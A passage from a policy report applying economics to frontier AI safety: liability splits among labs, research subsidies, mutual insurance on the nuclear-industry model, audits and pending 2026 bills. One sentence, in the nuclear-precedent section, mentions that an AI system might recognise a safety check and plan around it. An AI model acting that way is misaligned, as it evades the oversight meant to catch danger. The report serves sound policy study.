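| Uses a known safeguard on its own system | 100% | 33% |
| Does research, half of which leaks to each rival | 50% | 33% |
| Helps a rival fix a dangerous flaw | 0% | 33% |

Suppose a catastrophe would do $600 billion of damage, and a lab notices a flaw in a rival's containment software that adds 0.1 percentage points to the rival's hazard. Reporting the flaw is worth $200 million to the lab under the equal split, but nothing if the rival alone would pay. The split also gives labs a reason to inspect one another, but it gives each lab less reason to be careful itself. With the research costs from the three-lab example, the total hazard would be 7.5% under the split and 5% under individual liability, while the best level for society would be 2.5%.

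A law that charged every lab the full cost of a catastrophe would raise all the shares in the table to 100%. Three labs would then pay a total of $1.8 trillion for a $600 billion catastrophe, and one lab's mistake could ruin the other two, even if they had been careful.

### Damage beyond what the labs own

Both rules work only if the labs can pay. Suppose each of the three labs owns $1 trillion and a catastrophe does $100 trillion of damage. Under individual liability, the responsible lab can lose only its $1 trillion, so the private share falls from 50% to 0.5%. Under the equal split, each lab owes $33 trillion but can lose only $1 trillion, so the share falls from 33% to 1%.

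The split now gives the stronger incentive, because under it any catastrophe ruins every lab. The total hazard would be 1.5% under the split and 3% under individual liability. With these numbers, the split does better once the damage exceeds $1.5 trillion. Both hazards are still far above the best total hazard of 0.015%.

Trout considers a compromise in which the industry pays only for losses that the responsible company cannot cover. If a catastrophe did $2 trillion of damage, the responsible lab would pay $1 trillion and the other two labs would pay $500 billion each. The private share would be 38%, compared with 33% under the equal split and 25% under individual liability. Trout thinks collective liability would make the labs' common interest more obvious, but doubts that it would be enough to make them cooperate.

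### Paying for research

A subsidy can correct the spillover without making anyone liable. In the three-lab example with $100 trillion of damage, if the government paid 45% of the cost of alignment research, the labs would do $45 billion of research instead of $36 billion. The government would pay $20 billion of that, and the total hazard would fall from 2.7% to 1.5%. A subsidy could even offset the externality's effect on research, but it would have to cover 99.45% of the cost.

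The form of the payment matters because free public research can displace the labs' own. If public researchers gave every lab two units of usable knowledge for free, the labs in the model would cut their own research from $36 billion to $6 billion, and the total hazard would stay at 2.7%, because each lab would still stop when another unit was no longer worth its cost. A subsidy avoids this by making the next unit cheaper. Real public research may displace less of the labs' work, especially if it addresses questions that no lab would pay to study.

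Exploratory research is the obvious candidate for a prize or a grant. The earlier $600 million programme had a 10% chance of producing a result worth $4 billion to the lab that paid for it, so its expected value to the lab was only $400 million. A prize of just over $2 billion for publishing a successful result, or a grant of just over $200 million, would make the programme worth funding. The grant suits a lab that is short of cash, but the government pays it even if the research fails.

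Labs could also fund research together. In the three-lab example, a catastrophe costs the responsible lab $1 trillion and the other two $100 billion each. A joint venture that counted all these losses would take account of 1.2% of the damage, about twice the share each lab counts alone. The total hazard would fall to 1.25%, or to 0.83% if the labs also shared everything they learned.

Felstead lists several ways for labs to work together, including joint safety tests, shared computing power, reports of near misses and models built jointly for testing. Antitrust law is an obstacle, but probably a smaller one for joint research than for agreements to slow development. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint research ventures, which means weighing their benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement to pause development would look more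 like a restriction on output, one of the main antitrust concerns Felstead discusses.

Subsidies, prizes and joint ventures do little to correct a lab's decisions about speed or release. They also give a lab little reason to use what it learns. The lab in the earlier example would gain $1 billion from using a published monitoring method but spend $2 billion running it, so it would not use the method even if the public had paid to invent it.

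### Insurance that could act on both

After a catastrophe, a court can take no more than a lab owns. A regulator could instead charge the lab beforehand for the expected damage, which is much smaller than the damage from an actual catastrophe. Suppose it charged each of the three labs its hazard multiplied by $100 trillion. A lab with a hazard of 0.91% would owe $910 billion. It would do more alignment research until its hazard fell to about 0.01% and the charge to $10 billion, which it could afford. The total hazard would fall to 0.03%, the same as if each lab could pay for all the damage it caused.

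The regulator would have to measure the hazard, though. Mistaking a hazard of one in 10,000 for one in 1,000 would raise the charge from $10 billion to $100 billion, and nobody can yet estimate such risks that precisely.

An insurance premium is a practical version of such a charge. But insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers can more than offset it if they inspect their customers, pay for safety research, charge riskier customers more, and refuse to cover those who ignore basic precautions.

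Trout thinks the effect of mandatory insurance would depend on how the law is designed. If many AI companies had to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would concentrate on small, frequent accidents, and the largest companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. He would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and would ban captives and the usual exclusions, such as the one for harm from biological weapons.

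Based on what insurers told him, Trout expects that some would sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of that amount. He doubts the market would supply much more than $500 million. The government should therefore encourage the labs to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. If the labs refused, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly.

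A mutual would address the externality by setting safety conditions and charging for risk. It would also address the spillover, because all its members would pay for research they could all use. Trout describes this as forcing the labs into a joint venture on safety.

Premiums alone would be a weak incentive. At a premium of 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million, which is little to a company worth over $1 trillion. The insurer's incentive to do research would also be small. If a project would lower the hazard at each of three labs by 0.1 percentage points, an outside insurer that covered each lab for $2 billion would save only $6 million in expected claims. The labs would gain $3.6 billion, counting everything they could lose, so a mutual insurer acting for the labs that own it would have much more reason to fund the project.

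Trout expects that raising the limit beyond a certain level would do little to increase safety efforts. That may be true of a lab that already fears ruin, but it does not give an outside insurer a reason to spend billions on research. Even the mutual would take into account only 1.2% of the project's $300 billion benefit to society.

### The nuclear precedent

Trout's main precedent is the American nuclear industry. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, public anger and tighter regulation hurt every operator, including those with good safety records. The companies realised that they were "hostages of each other" and created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants, conduct research and spread good practice.

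They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but in one case it got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers the system an unusually effective example of self-regulation.

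The accident happened even though the operators already had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, which is owned by investors. Trout reports evidence that this insurer makes a serious effort to monitor its customers, and notes that nobody can tell how many accidents would have happened without it. He takes this history as a sign that mutuals work better. One accident is weak evidence for that, but he also finds that mutuals account for nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety.

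Federal regulators can also revoke a plant's licence, and Trout cites an argument that the threat of stricter rules keeps the industry's self-regulation working. The nuclear case therefore better supports combining insurance with a regulator than relying on insurance alone.

AI labs would find it harder to cooperate than American power companies did in 1979, when most of those companies were regional monopolies and could help one another without losing customers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that existing forms of oversight were built for slower technologies within one country, and for risks that people could describe in advance and whose harm they could mostly undo. An AI system might also recognise a safety check and plan around it.

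Trout acknowledges that pricing would be difficult and that insurers might have to rely on crude measures, such as the scale of a lab's operations. Premiums could then discourage a lab from deploying its models too widely but would not reward it for better safeguards. He also does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI, so that research would still need public grants.

If a company is liable only for negligence, courts usually compare its behaviour with normal practice in its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could reduce its claims by keeping standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless.

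### Speed limits, mergers and audits

Gan's common rule, which sets the same limit on capability research for every lab, directly limits the competition between them. In his main scenario, the rule that is best for the labs cuts the probability of catastrophe to about 6%, but it lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. If the rule could extend the period by at most a year, the probability would still be 47%.

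The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. It does not limit the speed of AI development. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies have agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026.

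Gan points out in his paper on computing power that the accord also doesn't specify how much computing power should go to safety research, or whether it should come from serving customers or from capability research. To see how much the audits could achieve by increasing safety effort, he calculates the effect of every lab doing more safety research.

| Computing power for safety research | Computing power that racing labs put into capability research | Risk with racing labs | Risk under a common rule |
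|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In Gan's model, giving safety research five times as much computing power lowers the risk by 21 percentage points. The reduction would be larger if the labs did not respond by racing faster. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. If extra computing power speeds up alignment research more than he assumes, it would also lower the risk more.

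Gan's model also leaves out the audits, which might catch a dangerous AI system before its release. But the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals may learn little from them.

A compulsory accord would keep labs from leaving, though they would still have an incentive to race. *Who Can Say No?* warns that a voluntary contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a lab that has to stop years of work can withdraw or move the work abroad. Investors, insurers and cloud providers could make outside supervision a condition of doing business with a lab. The paper concludes that such conditions would bind only willing labs, and that the most powerful systems will need licensing, compulsory reporting and penalties.

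Mergers weaken the contest by reducing the number of competitors. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs and 75% with three. But the model assumes each lab has the same computing power regardless of the number of labs, whereas a merged lab would have the chips of both its predecessors and could use them to go faster. A merger can also reduce the spillover, since findings that used to help a rival now help another part of the same company. It does little about the catastrophe externality, because even a monopoly would ignore most of the harm to the public.

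### One instrument for each failure

Robert Stavins, one of the economists who described the two market failures in clean technology, wrote in a 2010 essay for Grist, an environmental news site, that "two market failures require the use of two policy instruments." This general rule can be tested in climate policy, because economists have estimated the cost of using one instrument without the other.

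Fischer and Newell (2008), in *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, modelled American electricity generation in two stages. Companies invest in renewable energy research during the first stage, which lasts five years, and use the results during the second, which lasts 20 years. The economists assumed that a company keeps half the benefit of its research, and compared policies that each cut carbon dioxide emissions by 4.8%.

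| Policy | Cost compared with an emissions price alone |
|---|---|
| Emissions price of $7 a ton | 1 |
| Subsidy for producing renewable electricity | 2.5 |
| Subsidy that covers 88% of research costs | 12.5 |
| Emissions price of $4.50 a ton, with subsidies for research and for learning from experience | Slightly below zero |

The costs leave out the environmental benefits. The research subsidy does badly by itself because it gives power companies no reason to burn less coal while they wait for better technology. Research therefore has to grow about fortyfold to make renewable energy cheap enough to meet the target later. In the combined policy, the government pays only half of research costs. That subsidy alone would cut emissions by just 1.4%, but it lowers the emissions price needed to reach the target.

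These results support using separate instruments, and they also show that some instruments are better substitutes than others. Relying on research alone cost 3.5 times as much as an emissions price when Fischer and Newell assumed that companies kept only a quarter of the benefit of their research, and 44 times as much when they assumed that research was less productive. No other single policy was cheaper than the emissions price in any of their tests.

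Their model covers modest improvements to existing technology, not breakthroughs. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues took a longer view and modeled researchers who choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology. They also found that the best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies. Relying on the tax alone cost society the equivalent of 1% to 3.2% of its consumption. In one case, the initial tax had to be 40 times as high without the subsidy as with it.

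But Acemoglu and colleagues are more optimistic about research subsidies. If clean and dirty energy are close substitutes, a temporary subsidy can prevent an environmental disaster, because companies choose clean technology without further help once it is good enough.

If a new alignment method makes models both safer and more useful, labs will adopt it for commercial reasons, as they did with human feedback, so subsidizing its invention may be enough. If the method always makes a model slower or more expensive, labs will also need a reason to use it. Research subsidies are therefore a better substitute for liability or regulation when the goal is everyday reliability than when it is protection against rare catastrophes.

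Governments do not always follow the economists' advice. *The Law and Economics of Subsidies* (Driesen and Popp, 2025) describes how the main American climate law of 2022 offered subsidies first estimated at about $370 billion but put no price on carbon. Subsidies are popular with the companies that receive them, so a government could find it easier to fund alignment research than to make labs pay for the risks they create.

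AI also lacks a good equivalent of the emissions price. A power company can measure its carbon dioxide and pay for each ton, while the hazard a lab creates is disputed and the harm may come all at once. Climate policy supports treating the two failures separately, but it does not show that a charge on AI risk would be as cheap or effective as a carbon price. Governments may have to rely more on direct rules, such as requiring tests before a release.

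### Proposals in late 2026

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI are before Congress, none of them law as of December 4, 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table lists them alongside the accord and public research funding.

| Measure | Status | Main provision | What it mainly corrects |
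|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Externality |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Contest |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Externality, in release decisions |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, since revised | Sets up evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Externality, if the government blocks dangerous models |
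| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Internal controls and outside audits | Externality, through greater safety effort |
| Public alignment funding | Depends on each programme | Pays for findings that many labs can use | Spillover |

Liability under the SAFE AI Act would increase a lab's loss from harm it causes, but only up to the value of the lab, and so affect its research, use of safeguards and release decisions. The draft act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could help prevent harm too large for any company to pay for.

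Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, does not depend on a lab's wealth. A regulator that can recognise the danger can block a model that might do $100 trillion of damage as easily as one that might do $1 billion. Requiring approval would also make alignment research more valuable to labs that needed it to win approval, much as pollution limits raise the demand for scrubbers. It would do less to prevent harm during testing, before a developer asked for approval.

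Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act dates from July 23, 2026, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The act's evaluations could give the government better evidence about a model's dangers, but the effect on labs would depend on how readily the government used its power to block a release.

None of the listed provisions in the three bills pays a lab for findings that its rivals use. Stricter rules would make each lab want more safety knowledge, but a lab could still hope a competitor would pay to discover it. Trout considers public grants essential for this reason. The grants would correct the spillover most if they paid for exploratory work and required recipients to publish both successes and failures.

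Only the SAFE AI Act's power to limit capability growth acts directly on the contest. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is as long as the whole takeoff period in Gan's main scenario.
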